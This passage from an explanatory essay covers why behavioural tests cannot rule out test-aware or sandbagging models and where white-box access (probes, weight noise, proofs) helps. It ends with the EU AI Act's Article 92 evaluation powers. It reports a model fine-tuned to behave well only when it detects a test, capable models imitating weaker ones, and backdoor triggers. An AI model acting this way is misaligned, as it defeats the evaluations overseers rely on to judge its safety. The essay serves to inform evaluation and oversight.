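A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that no analysis of test results can distinguish two models that behave identically under the test but differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply when a prompt clearly signaled a test, and it behaved differently in equivalent situations without the signal. The experiment shows that developers can build such a model, but not that one would arise by accident. It also undermines Cen and Alur's statement that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behavior in practice, though they list manipulation by developers as an unsolved problem. Testers can reduce the risk by sending real users' inputs through ordinary accounts.

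Hidden abilities are even harder to detect. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that behavioral tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but can't show that it is unable to draw it unless the model cooperates. A capable model that exactly imitates a weaker one gives the same answers, so no number of queries will reveal the difference.

### When internal access would help

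In the small network, a tester can use the weights to directly find inputs that activate the faulty neuron. But this works because the fault has its own neuron and the inputs can change gradually. In larger networks, an idle neuron is weak evidence of a fault, because neuron coverage has a poor record on ordinary inputs.

Reading activations is of limited help when the trigger is missing from the tests. If the trigger is snow, for example, a tester who has no pictures of snow has no activations for it either. If the sample includes some triggered inputs and the trigger leaves a distinct pattern, grouping the activations may separate those inputs from the rest. Srivastava points out that a trigger scattered at random leaves no such pattern.

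Srivastava concludes that white-box testing avoids the limits on queries. The proof relies on a probe, a classifier that detects the trigger from the model's internals. But the white-box tester also has samples from real use, which the black-box tester in the main theorem doesn't have. With those samples, queries alone would have found the snow failure, so the comparison doesn't show how much the internal access contributed.

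Probes also can't prove that a model lacks something. Mahran shows that a probe proves nothing about differences between internal states it doesn't distinguish. In the example from Casper and colleagues, a classifier that finds no trace of the user's politics may be looking in the wrong place or for the wrong pattern. A negative result is still evidence of absence, and that evidence is stronger if several different probes agree.

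The case for internal access is stronger when testing for hidden abilities. Fine-tuning can bring back behavior that a model has learned not to show, and Mahran cites findings that adding random noise to a model's weights can expose deliberate underperformance. An outsider limited to queries can't add noise to the weights, and can fine-tune the model only if the provider offers that as a service.

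Access to a system's workings can also reduce the number of tests needed for a failure bound. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes proving part of a program correct and testing only the rest. A white-box tester can prove that the small network is right wherever x1 + x2 is 3 or less, because h3 is zero there. If only 1% of real inputs lie outside that region, 30 random tests outside it with no failures would support an overall bound of 0.1%. Without the proof, the same bound would take 3,000 such tests drawn from all real inputs. (In this network, the first of the 30 would reveal the fault if the tester sees the full output.) The proof is easy here because the network has only three neurons, and it would be much harder with millions.

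### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate a model either to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate EU-level systemic risks. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (APIs are the interfaces through which programs send queries). A provider that refuses can be fined.

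Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but the rules for applying it do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the forms of access that a request may include:

- APIs and internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs

Evaluators' access may match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. With the weights and the ability to inspect a running system, they could measure activations and compute gradients, and so apply any white-box method that suits a language model. Training data, which several coverage criteria also need, is not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive.

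The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's access. This keeps the evaluation confidential and makes it harder for the provider to learn the test inputs and train the model on them.

The regulation allows nearly everything that Casper and colleagues ask for in audits, but like Cen and Alur, it ties access to purpose by requiring each request to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The Commission can appoint independent outside experts, who must keep the provider's secrets.

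Article 92 gives customers, journalists and academics no right of access unless the Commission appoints them. It also covers only general-purpose models, so it doesn't give anyone access to the weights of a shoe classifier in a phone app.
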